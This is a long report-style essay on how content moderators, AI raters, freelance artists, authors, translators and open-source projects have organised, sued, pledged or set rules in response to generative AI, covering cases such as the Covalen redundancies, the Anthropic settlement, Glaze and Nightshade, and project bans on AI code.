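In the United States, about 1,400 people rate the answers of Google's AI for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Staffing agencies supply some of these raters. The Nation (2025) reports that agency raters earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agencies took their share. One rater was classified as temporary for a year and had no paid holidays.

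The raters have no recognised union, but they have organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits contractors as well as Google's own staff. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) alleging that workers on Google's AI had been illegally silenced over pay. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people in the first months of 2025 and over 200 more in August. If the NLRB finds that a company retaliated, it can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages, so a large company risks relatively little money by breaking the law.

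The raters would have a stronger position if the board ruled that Google was their joint employer, meaning that it controls enough of their working conditions to share the duty to bargain. Two other groups of Google contractors have won such rulings, but their experience is discouraging.

The first group moderated content for YouTube Music through Cognizant, an outsourcing company. They went on strike in February 2023 over an order to return to the office, and in April they voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Google refused to bargain. About a year later the whole team lost their jobs, and they found out while some of them were addressing the city council in Austin, Texas. Google said Cognizant's contract had ended. The union alleged retaliation, and the NLRB already had 11 open charges against the two companies, according to Fortune (2024).

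The second group worked on Google's help pages through Accenture. They began organising in June 2023, after managers asked them to handle lewd prompts for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Fortune (2023) reported that Google and Accenture decided that summer to cut most of the team's jobs and move the work overseas. The remaining workers voted to unionise in November. Google appealed against the joint-employer ruling, so the union settled for an agreement with Accenture alone. The agreement bans keystroke logging and guarantees remote work, but it covers only about 25 people.

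Google could avoid bargaining without winning either argument, because an appeal can last longer than an outsourcing contract, and once the contract ends there may be nobody left to bargain for. The Accenture agreement suggests that unions can still get useful terms on matters the contractor controls, such as remote work. Better pay is harder to get, and a guarantee of future work is probably impossible without the client.

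### Moderators who lose their jobs to AI

TikTok directly employed its moderators in Berlin and London, so they knew whom to bargain with, but this did not save their jobs. In July 2025 staff in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace a team of about 150 with AI and outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, wanted severance worth three years' pay and a further 12 months' notice. TikTok refused to negotiate with ver.di, and the strike does not appear to have changed its plan.

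In London, TikTok announced several hundred job cuts in August 2025, about a week before moderators were due to vote on whether to recognise United Tech and Allied Workers, the union that later began organising at Meta. The vote did not go ahead. Some of the dismissed moderators have since taken legal action accusing TikTok of union busting, which the company denies. German strikers at least had a chance to disrupt the service, but a company that already plans to do without its moderators has less reason to fear a strike than a studio in the middle of a film.

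Covalen's staff in Dublin faced both indirect employment and a client, Meta, that wanted to automate their work. The company first proposed about 400 redundancies in November 2025, and some 300 people lost their jobs. In January 2026, members of Ireland's Communications Workers' Union went on strike for recognition, better conditions and collective bargaining, according to the union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026). In March, Meta said it would rely more on AI and less on contractors for moderation. In April, Covalen proposed about 720 more redundancies, out of a workforce that had numbered about 2,000 in January.

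Staff went on strike again in May and marched to Meta's Dublin headquarters. Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the union's head of organising, said outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition" (RTÉ, *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*). Covalen replied that it was consulting staff and meeting its legal obligations. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), many of the workers would get no severance because they had been there for less than two years, and Covalen offered the others the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year of service. Irish law does not require an employer to recognise a union, however many staff join it.

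The workers also objected to a Meta policy that bars anyone who leaves one of its contractors from joining another for at least six months. The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) reports that some had received offers of other work. Only Meta, not Covalen, could drop this rule, and doing so would cost Meta almost nothing. No recognition agreement at Covalen appears to have become public by early December 2026.

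A Spanish case may produce a clearer answer on what the client owes. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 Meta moderators in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract. The main unions agreed a redundancy package, but a smaller one, FIST, sued Telus and Meta to have the dismissals cancelled. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported that FIST argued in September 2026 that the dismissals were retaliation, because more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over pay discrimination. Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026) reported that on 20 November the Catalan court put off its ruling until it could see the contract between Meta and the Barcelona subcontractor. That contract could show how much control Meta had, and workers rarely get to see such contracts.

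### A right to refuse to train a replacement

Covalen's moderators helped to train the AI tools that are now taking over their work. Golden, in *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, argues that workers should have the right to refuse to train their AI replacements, along with notice of new AI systems and retraining if they lose their jobs. The right to refuse is difficult to turn into a workable rule, though it is clearly appealing and resembles the objection of Meta's own employees to being recorded for AI training.

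An annotator could refuse a task that plainly consists of teaching a model to do her job. But a moderator's ordinary decisions can also train a model, and she could not withhold them without stopping work altogether. A right to refuse would have to cover what the company later does with her decisions, which a contractor may not know. If only a few people refused, the client could send the work to another country. A contractor that sells AI training could hardly agree to a general refusal, because it would have nothing left to sell.

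The right might be more useful as a bargaining tool. A whole team that could lawfully refuse to label data until the company agreed on severance would have some leverage while the client still needed the labels. Covalen's staff went on strike in May, after the company had proposed the redundancies, and by then they had probably lost much of that leverage.

### What engineers and contractors can do for each other

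Labellers and moderators mostly ask for higher pay, psychiatric care and decent severance, unlike the engineers who campaign over military contracts or monitoring. None of the lawsuits in Nairobi or the strikes in Dublin aimed to stop a company developing AI. The Kenyan moderators allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour while counterparts in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, at least 40 of those in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication to cope, so it is not surprising that they put treatment ahead of a say in which tools they use.

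The two groups can still help each other. The Alphabet Workers Union gave contractors an existing organisation to join and brought charges on their behalf. The Accenture team got a contract as a result, but the union could not save the YouTube Music jobs.

The petition against tracking asked Meta to spare contract workers as well as employees. In practice, solidarity did not go much further. In June 2026 Meta let the engineers it had moved into data labelling choose whether to stay, but Covalen's annotators, who had marched on its Dublin office a few weeks earlier, had no such choice.

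Contractors may do better by organising across a whole outsourcing company. In Colombia, Teleperformance agreed to let its 40,000 workers form a union after an investigation exposed the conditions of TikTok moderators, Computer Weekly reports. A union that large could survive losing one client, which the YouTube Music team could not.

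## What can freelance artists and authors do without an employer to bargain with?

An outsourced moderator can at least strike against the contractor that pays her, but a freelance illustrator has no employer. She might draw a book cover for a publisher in March and a monster for a game studio in May. She has no bargaining unit, so no union can negotiate a contract that will also cover her next client. Most freelancers who campaign about AI want developers to ask permission and pay before training on their work. Translators, narrators and cover artists also want publishers and studios to stop replacing them with AI.

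### When a joint refusal counts as a cartel

Suppose 40 American illustrators agree that none of them will draw a cover for less than $2,000 or sign a contract that allows AI training. Labour law would generally protect employees who made a similar demand together, but competition law treats the illustrators as 40 small businesses. A court could therefore regard the minimum price as price-fixing and the refusal to sign as a group boycott. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, says in *Creators Request Collective Bargaining Rights* that freelancers face potential liability if they jointly reject particular terms, demand better pay or "boycott bad actors".

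A sympathetic cause may not protect freelancers who organize a boycott. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients at hourly rates set by the city, stopped taking new cases until the city raised those rates. The city soon did, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott had been illegal price-fixing.

Unions have had an exemption from competition law since 1914, and some lawyers think it already covers many freelancers. Estreicher and Samuel (2025) argue in *Labor's Antitrust Immunity for Independent-Contractor Workers* that contractors may organise and bargain if they mainly sell their own labour and have invested little capital. The FTC, one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law, took a similar view in a policy statement, which doesn't bind the courts. The argument fits an illustrator who takes a commission, and is plainly selling her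 labour, better than a novelist who licenses a finished book for AI training and looks more like the owner of a product. Many authors would most like to negotiate those training licences together.

Congress has not exempted freelance creators' bargaining from competition law. The Authors Guild has drafted two bills, according to its *Collective Bargaining*. One would give freelancers bargaining rights under the National Labor Relations Act, and the other would create the competition law exemption. The Protect Working Musicians Act would let independent musicians negotiate jointly with streaming platforms and AI companies, though *The Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023 Explained* finds it unclear which AI companies the bill would cover. Deborah Ross, the bill's sponsor, has since reintroduced it. Even if it passed, no AI company would have to pay anything, as AI Musicpreneur points out.

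Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022, self-employed people who work alone can in many cases negotiate collectively over their working conditions without breaking EU competition law. A publisher can still decline to negotiate with them.

American freelancers can still legally petition legislators together, sue, or sign a public letter that does not commit signers to a price or a boycott. Their campaigns have mostly taken these forms.

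### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation, owned by the game company Epic Games, is a website where film and game artists show their portfolios to possible employers. AI images began appearing on its home page in early December 2022, and days later users started uploading a "No AI Art" picture to their portfolios, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* reports that thousands of artists joined in and demanded that the site remove AI content. At one point the protest pictures nearly took over the home page.

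ArtStation refused to ban AI images. It promised tags that would let artists allow or forbid the use of their work in AI training, with separate choices for commercial and non-commercial models, according to Basic Income Today's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*. The tags did not address what the site displayed, which was why the protest had begun. They also came too late for pictures that developers had already used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and would protect artists only if developers respected them.

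The artists had some leverage because a portfolio site depends on the work they post. But an artist who left would have become harder for employers to find, so most could not risk taking the protest much further.

### From AI developers to publishers

In October 2024, the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex organised the Statement on AI Training, which was aimed at developers. Its single sentence calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training a "major, unjust threat" to their makers' livelihoods. The signatories included members of ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure, the actor Julianne Moore and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, according to Associated Press' *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024). Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* reports that the statement later reached nearly 50,000 signatures. It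 named no company and set no deadline, which made it easy to sign but gave developers little reason to respond.

Publishers were allies in this campaign. Penguin Random House signed in the same month and told its authors so in *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024). The company gave up very little by signing, since publishers also want developers to pay for books.

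In June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff and Dennis Lehane, asked publishers to limit their own use of AI. Another 1,100 people signed within a day, according to *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (Veltman, 2025). The letter, Lit Hub's *Against AI*, asks publishers to make seven pledges. They would not release machine-written books, invent authors to promote them, or use AI for design, and they would hire only human narrators for audiobooks. The other three pledges protect publishing staff. Publishers would not replace employees with AI tools, create jobs overseeing AI output, or reassign copy-editors to correct a machine's copy-editing.

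Most of the pledges apply only to AI "built on the stolen work" of artists, or use similar wording. A publisher could therefore argue that the pledges allow a model trained entirely on licensed books to write novels and design covers. Only the pledge not to replace employees has no such condition. The signatories probably thought of theft and replacement as one problem, but this wording would stop protecting authors from replacement if developers started paying for training data.

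The authors promised that their future contracts would reflect these beliefs "to every extent possible". This is much weaker than a threat to withhold books, which might have brought them closer to an illegal boycott. Unlike a bestselling novelist, a first-time author usually cannot insist on such terms alone.

Jane Friedman, a publishing analyst, thought the biggest publishers were unlikely to adopt blanket prohibitions (Friedman, in *Authors ask publishers to stand with them against AI*), and none appears to have accepted all seven pledges. The A.V. Club's *Read This* reports that in October 2026 bestselling authors complained anonymously to Wired that large publishers were forcing AI tools into the editing and production of their books, and that the results included made-up quotations. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) notes that publishers have cancelled several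 books for seeming to contain AI text. Many authors now fear being falsely accused of using AI, either by an editor or because of an unreliable detector. Some publishers seem to be stricter about their authors' use of AI than their own.

A milder approach also failed, this time because authors rejected it. On 14 October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, launched an international charter with other creative organisations. Publishers, agents and prize bodies that signed would assess the risks of each AI use, publish a policy on permitted uses, push for systems based on consent, and disclose AI content that made up a material part of a work. Albanese (2026), in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, lists Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier among the charter's supporters.

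Within a week the society had withdrawn from its own charter. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) reports that a clarifying statement from its chief executive had not calmed members. The novelist KJ Charles wrote about the charter "more in anger than in sorrow" (Charles, in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*). The charter's text acknowledged serious concerns about unpaid training and lost work, but it asked publishers to use generative AI responsibly when many writers would presumably rather they didn't use it at all. The society planned to discuss its next steps at a general meeting on 19 November, according to Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*. (Labels for books that people wrote without AI raise separate problems of proof.)

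### How British creators stopped a copyright exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Under that plan a photographer would have had to reserve her rights over all her pictures online, including copies on websites she did not control.

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. Its track titles, read in order, spelled out a demand that the government not "legalize music theft to benefit AI companies", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush among 1,000+ artists to release silent album*. Elton John and Paul McCartney also opposed the plan. The dispute then moved to Parliament, where the two houses sent a data bill back and forth until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment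 by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

Ministers dropped the opt-out copyright exemption as their preferred option in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 3 per cent of the 11,520 responses they received supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many responses repeated campaigners' template letters, so the 3 per cent is a better measure of how well creators organised than of public opinion. Some technology companies also disliked the proposal because they thought it was stricter than the rules abroad.

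Creators won much less than they had asked for. Britain still has no law that makes developers disclose what they trained on. In a letter of 13 October 2026 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright and when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin. A petition for compulsory disclosure drew over 10,000 signatures (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*), enough for a written reply but far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate.

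British law also has limited reach. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States under American law. A government can also revive a copyright exception it has dropped. Australia ruled one out in October 2025, but a year later a leaked plan showed that it was considering an opt-out scheme like the one Britain had abandoned, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

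### American creators demand licences

Nearly 800 American creators, including Cyndi Lauper, Questlove and R.E.M., backed the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign on 22 January 2026. WSTW (2026) reports that they were asking for transparency, licensing and payment, not a ban on AI. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include the American Federation of Musicians, organised the effort.

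Their best argument was that licences already existed. Several AI companies had signed deals with owners of creative work, which showed that a market was possible, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). Those deals don't prove that developers could license everything they use. A developer can license a huge catalogue from one record company, but it would have to find millions of individual illustrators and agree a price with each. When a large owner licenses work, the people who made it may also get little of the fee. Studios must now notify Hollywood unions of training licences, but most freelancers get no such notice.

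Collecting societies, which license many people's work together and divide the income, could help with both problems. In her letter, Dinenage called the British market for collective AI licences "emerging" and asked what the government was doing to support smaller creators in it. For a novelist, such a licence may be the closest lawful substitute for a collective agreement, although some authors would not allow training on their work at any price.

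### Translators and dubbing actors in Europe

Translators have mostly campaigned against replacement. In a Society of Authors survey in early 2024, 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, though members with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Since 2023 a French collective called En Chair et en Os ("in flesh and bone") has campaigned for human translation and against "post-editing", in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, usually for a lower fee. Literary translators have no industry-wide contract like the one that requires Hollywood studios to pay first-draft rates for work on AI-generated scripts.

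In 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning said it would try AI translation on a few commercial novels, and translators objected that readers would get worse books. Machine translation has improved a lot since then, so arguments about quality are now weaker than arguments about pay or consent.

Dubbing actors can identify a copied voice more easily than translators can identify copied prose. French performers have campaigned under the slogan #TouchePasMaVF, roughly "hands off my French version", for legal protection of human dubbing. In 2025 Françoise Cadol, the French voice of Lara Croft, objected when an AI imitation of her voice appeared in an update to several Tomb Raider games. The publisher, Aspyr, apologised and removed it. In early 2026 German dubbing actors began refusing work for Netflix over a contract clause on AI training. Netflix could release programmes with subtitles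 instead, but German viewers are used to dubbing, so the actors had more leverage than most freelancers.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists have tried to make their pictures harder to train on. Anyone can further train an image generator on a few dozen pictures by one illustrator and produce new pictures that resemble hers. In 2023, Ben Zhao, Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program to protect individual styles from this kind of imitation.

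If an artist draws in fine ink lines, Glaze first picks a very different style, such as thick oil paint, and makes a version of her drawing in it. It then adjusts the original's pixels slightly so that an AI model's numerical representation of the drawing is as close as possible to that of the oil version, while keeping the changes below a visibility limit. People still see an ink drawing, perhaps with faint texture, but a generator trained on it learns to imitate oil paint. In the researchers' tests, artists judged that Glaze had disrupted the mimicry more than 92 per cent of the time.

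Nightshade, which the same laboratory released in January 2024, disrupts the link that image models learn between words and pictures. It alters a picture of a dog so that the picture's numerical form resembles that of a cat, while the caption "dog" stays the same. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

In the laboratory's tests, fewer than 100 pictures altered with Nightshade could corrupt a single prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion, because relatively few of the billions of pictures in a large training set show any particular thing. One artist's pictures would still be lost among those billions, so to have an effect outside the laboratory, many artists would have to alter pictures of the same subjects, and a developer would have to collect them. Nightshade also gives an artist little direct protection for her own style. Her use of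 it adds to the costs of developers who take pictures without permission, and the researchers hope that this will make licences look cheaper by comparison. People downloaded the program about 250,000 times in its first five days, though nobody knows how many of them altered pictures that a developer later used.

Both defences later proved fragile in tests. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues, several of them at ETH Zurich, showed that simple processing could defeat Glaze and similar tools. One of the most effective methods was to add a little random noise to a picture and then run it through ordinary image-enlarging software. The Chicago team updated Glaze in response, but artists cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded. Someone who wants to imitate a style can save the pictures and wait for a better removal tool.

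In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a system that recognised pictures altered with Nightshade 99.98 per cent of the time and could remove much of the alteration. Detection alone might suit many artists, because a developer that discarded every altered picture would leave their work out. Removal is much worse for them because it makes the pictures usable again. Glaze may still deter casual imitators who don't want the extra work, but neither program now looks reliable against a determined developer.

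### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds everyone who does not opt out. Freelancers can use one to confront a company together without agreeing on prices. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using pirated books to train its Claude models.

Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but may not use pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. On 20 July 2026 another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled 53 objections and gave the settlement final approval (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). It covers more than 482,000 works at about $3,000 each (Associated Press,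 *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). Authors often have to share that amount with their publishers. Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement is the largest copyright recovery in US history, but it compensates authors for piracy rather than paying them to license their books for training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought a copy of each book for a tiny fraction of $3,000, and the authors would have had no claim over the training. The settlement also set no precedent for other developers, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. It gave authors no right to refuse future training and no continuing payments.

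The class got a single payment on terms negotiated by lawyers and three named authors, whereas a union contract would come up for renewal and members would vote on it. Illustrators, and authors whose books were outside the class, got nothing. Many more cases are under way. By September 2026, authors had filed at least 15 lawsuits against AI companies and publishers had filed about 10, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), though some publishers were also forming partnerships with AI companies.

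### The developers' case

American developers mainly rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors case by case, and both sides have something to say about each:

| Factor | Developers' argument | Creators' argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Training extracts general patterns for a new purpose | The products are commercial and do the same job as the originals |
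| Nature of the work | Much training material is factual or functional | Novels, songs and illustrations are highly creative |
| Amount copied | A model needs whole works to learn, but users see little of any one | Developers copy entire works, and models can reproduce parts of them |
| Effect on the market | A new text does not replace any particular book | AI output competes with creators, who also lose licence fees |

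Google told the British government that its models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" and that they store learned relationships between pieces of text. That is broadly how training works, but models can also memorise text. When GEMA, a German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a chatbot's answers as evidence that the model had memorised them.

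Market effect may be the hardest fair use factor for developers. A chatbot that never copies a sentence could still produce thousands of romance novels that compete with human authors. US judges have disagreed about whether such competition counts against fair use. More than 70 American copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun when the British government reported in March 2026.

Developers also argue that they need far more material than they could license piece by piece, and that countries with strict rules will lose investment. In 2025 OpenAI urged the Trump administration to lighten regulation of fair use, while American publishers asked the administration to reject a "bloated fair use defense", according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*. The British government found the evidence on investment uncertain, but accepted that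 small developers may find it harder than large ones to move training abroad. Strict national rules could therefore favour the biggest companies.

An Indian government paper of December 2025 proposed a compulsory licence under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and a public agency would collect fees for the owners. This would meet developers' demand for access and creators' demand for payment, but owners could no longer refuse to let developers use their work.

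### Which targets gave way

Freelance creators have had the most success with legislators, at least in Britain, where they were defending a law that already favoured them. They have found it much harder to win new rights from the same government. ArtStation made a small concession but kept the AI images. Publishers joined authors against AI companies but were far less willing to restrict their own use of AI.

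AI developers have paid large sums when a court found that they had probably broken the law, and they have signed licences with owners of large collections, but they have not accepted a general duty to ask permission before using people's work. An illustrator with a few hundred pictures online has too small a catalogue to negotiate over and usually can't afford to sue alone. Pooling her pictures with those of other illustrators would make them worth licensing, but in the United States it is legally risky for the group to agree on a price.

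## What do professional pledges promise, and can they be kept?

American illustrators take a legal risk if they set prices together, but each can promise clients that she doesn't use AI. Technology and creative workers have made four main kinds of public pledge.

Some people promise not to use generative AI themselves. In July 2025, teachers and academics from around the world signed *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), in which they promised, among other things, not to use GenAI to mark students' work.

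Labels and certificates promise that people made a particular work. In February 2025, Alex Kanaris-Sotiriou, of the game studio Polygon Treehouse, and other independent developers launched a free "No Gen AI" seal, GamingOnLinux (2025) reported. The seal shows a golden cog with the words "This developer assures that no gen AI was used in this indie game", according to *Indie developers gen ai nexon arc raiders*.

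Projects and professional bodies also make rules about what they will accept. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, bans "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools, according to the policy quoted in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026).

Some technologists promise not to build certain systems. In 2018, thousands of AI researchers and over 160 organisations pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons.

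Four conditions largely determine whether a professional pledge binds anyone. The wording must be clear enough for people to agree on what would break it. Someone must be able to detect a breach, and the person responsible must lose something as a result. The signatory must also have something to withhold, such as rare skills or a place in a popular software project, because people give up nothing by refusing work they could not have done anyway.

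### The Authors Guild's certificate

The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in early 2026. An author signs a licence for each title, promising that people wrote the text, and can then print the mark on the cover. Non-members pay $10 per book and must verify their identity. The Guild says members had certified thousands of books by the time the scheme expanded.

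The Authors Guild's original terms for its Human Authored mark allowed authors to use AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining". *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the guild deleted the references to brainstorming and outlining after some authors objected and it accepted that a detailed AI outline could replace much of the creative work. The definition now covers only the text, and allows a trivial amount of AI output, such as spelling corrections. But the guild's *Human Authored FAQ* adds that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the "spirit" of the mark. An author who had a chatbot plot an entire thriller and then wrote every sentence herself would seem to meet the definition but violate the spirit of the mark, and it is unclear whether she would have broken her licence.

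The penalties are unusually serious for a pledge. An author who lies is liable for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and possibly for consumer fraud. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman reports that Mary Rasenberger, the guild's chief executive, told her few authors would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars". But a lawsuit would cost the guild at least six figures, and it has no reserve for litigation, so the risk to a dishonest author may be smaller than the contract suggests.

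Detection is the scheme's main weakness. The guild does not check manuscripts because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Friedman thinks certification means little without independent verification. The guild replies that publishers already rely on authors' signed assurances, for example that a book is original. This is a fair point about contracts, but AI use is harder to prove than plagiarism because there is usually no original to compare the text with.

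### How reliable are AI detectors?

A rival seal, Verify My Writing, does test the text. It runs a manuscript through Pangram, a commercial detector that uses patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a model wrote the text. It certifies books that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing.

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. That year, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors are considerably better, but if most of the people tested are honest, even a small error rate can mean that many of those flagged are innocent.

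Suppose 1,000 authors apply for a certificate and 20 of them used AI to write much of their books. A detector that catches 90 per cent of AI books and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones would flag 18 of those 20 authors and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of those flagged would be innocent. If 500 of the 1,000 had used AI, the same detector would catch 450 and wrongly flag only five. Detectors are therefore more useful to a publisher with good reason to suspect many of its manuscripts than to a guild whose applicants are mostly honest.

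That second situation may be realistic. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, Friedman guessed that between a quarter and half of books, particularly non-fiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Many of those authors probably thought their use was acceptable. A score also can't settle whether the AI text in a mixed manuscript is "trifling", as the guild's definition requires.

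Pledges about images can also be false. In 2023 a cover artist swore that the art for the novel *Bob the Wizard* was not AI-assisted, but this turned out to be false, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023). The same article examines the Authenticity Initiative, an early seal for authors that cost $50 a year and also relied on a voluntary promise.

### Awards and conventions

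Award organisers can penalise a broken pledge by taking back the prize. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The game's studio, Sandfall Interactive, had agreed when it entered that it had used no generative AI, but later confirmed that it had used some during production. The studio said the AI-generated images were temporary textures that it had replaced within days of the game's release.

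The organisers enforced a clear rule, but they relied on the studio's own admission, so a studio that said nothing might have kept its prizes. The "No Gen AI" seal is even easier to misuse. Developers do not register to use it, so nobody can withdraw it, and Kanaris-Sotiriou has no firm figures on how many games carry it.

In December 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association announced that works written partly with AI could compete for its Nebula Awards if their authors disclosed its use. Members were furious, and within days the association excluded such works altogether. Friedman commented that the ban was not a real policy unless the association enforced it with detection tools. In January 2026, San Diego Comic-Con barred AI images from its art show after artists complained about an older rule that let exhibitors show them but not sell them.

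### Why open-source projects ban AI code

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and often accept changes from strangers. On 2 December 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 30 projects that ban AI contributions, including OpenJDK, the main free version of the Java programming platform. Their maintainers' reasons vary. One listed project, a directory of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, bans AI-assisted submissions because it was receiving too many.

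The volume of contributions is a common complaint. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links its growth to how easy it has become to generate code, all of which someone still has to review. Reviewers used to treat tidy code as a sign that its author had thought about it, but in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026), a contributor to the Rust programming language explains that "polished technical products no longer indicate effort and understanding". Five Rust teams responded with rules on how contributors may use AI, without banning it.

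Other projects worry about copyright. NetBSD, a free operating system, presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. Gentoo's council banned AI-generated code in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics, according to Heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*.

*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) defends the programming language Zig's ban by comparing accepting a newcomer's code to a bet. A maintainer could often write the change faster than she can help a beginner fix it, but some beginners become trusted colleagues who do a lot of valuable work, so "you play the person, not the cards". The argument for the ban is that correcting a model's code does not train anyone.

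Cro also answers critics who point out that nobody can detect AI code reliably. Some contributors who denied using AI revealed it in later discussions by repeating a chatbot's mistakes. That method will work less well as models make fewer mistakes. But the argument about bets still holds, because a maintainer who works with someone for months will learn whether that person understands the code, regardless of who wrote it.

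### Which bans lasted?

The oldest bans have held up better than one might expect, though some projects have loosened theirs or decided against one:

| Project | Rule | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gentoo | Ban since April 2024 | In force on 30 November 2026 |
| NetBSD | AI code needs written approval | In force on 30 November 2026 |
| Zig | Total ban | Longer and stricter by July 2026 |
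| QEMU | Ban since June 2025 | Proposal to loosen it in May 2026; old ban still listed in October |
| Codeberg | No hosting of mostly AI-written projects | Adopted in July 2026 |
| Debian | No ban | Members rejected one in August 2026 |
| Libreboot | Total ban | Replaced in November 2026 |

According to Willison's *Zig project enforces strict anti-LLM contribution policy across all community interactions*, Zig's policy in April covered bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, including translations. Zig's *Code of Conduct* now also bans correcting spelling with AI, finding bugs with it, and talking about chatbots in the project's forums. The policy is clear, but much of it is impossible to police. For example, nobody can tell whether a contributor asked a chatbot for advice before writing a comment in her own words.

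Contributors to QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code. In 2025 the project decided that nobody could honestly do this for AI output. By May 2026, Bonzini (2026) was arguing in *docs/devel* that better tools had made an absolute ban "harder to justify", and that projects which accepted AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which QEMU could easily remove if a copyright problem emerged. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement. Another developer, Peter Maydell, asked why one maintainer should be able to approve an exception if the legal risk fell on the whole project.

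Debian, one of the largest Linux projects, held a vote that included a proposal to forbid contributions "written with the use or assistance" of generative AI (*General Resolution*, 2026). *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the winning option allows AI, makes contributors answerable for what they submit, and encourages them to disclose their AI use without requiring it. Some members found the vote difficult. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026), Hertzog writes that he would make language models disappear if he could, but he feared that the vote could divide the project and that a rule Debian later struggled to defend would drive new contributors away.

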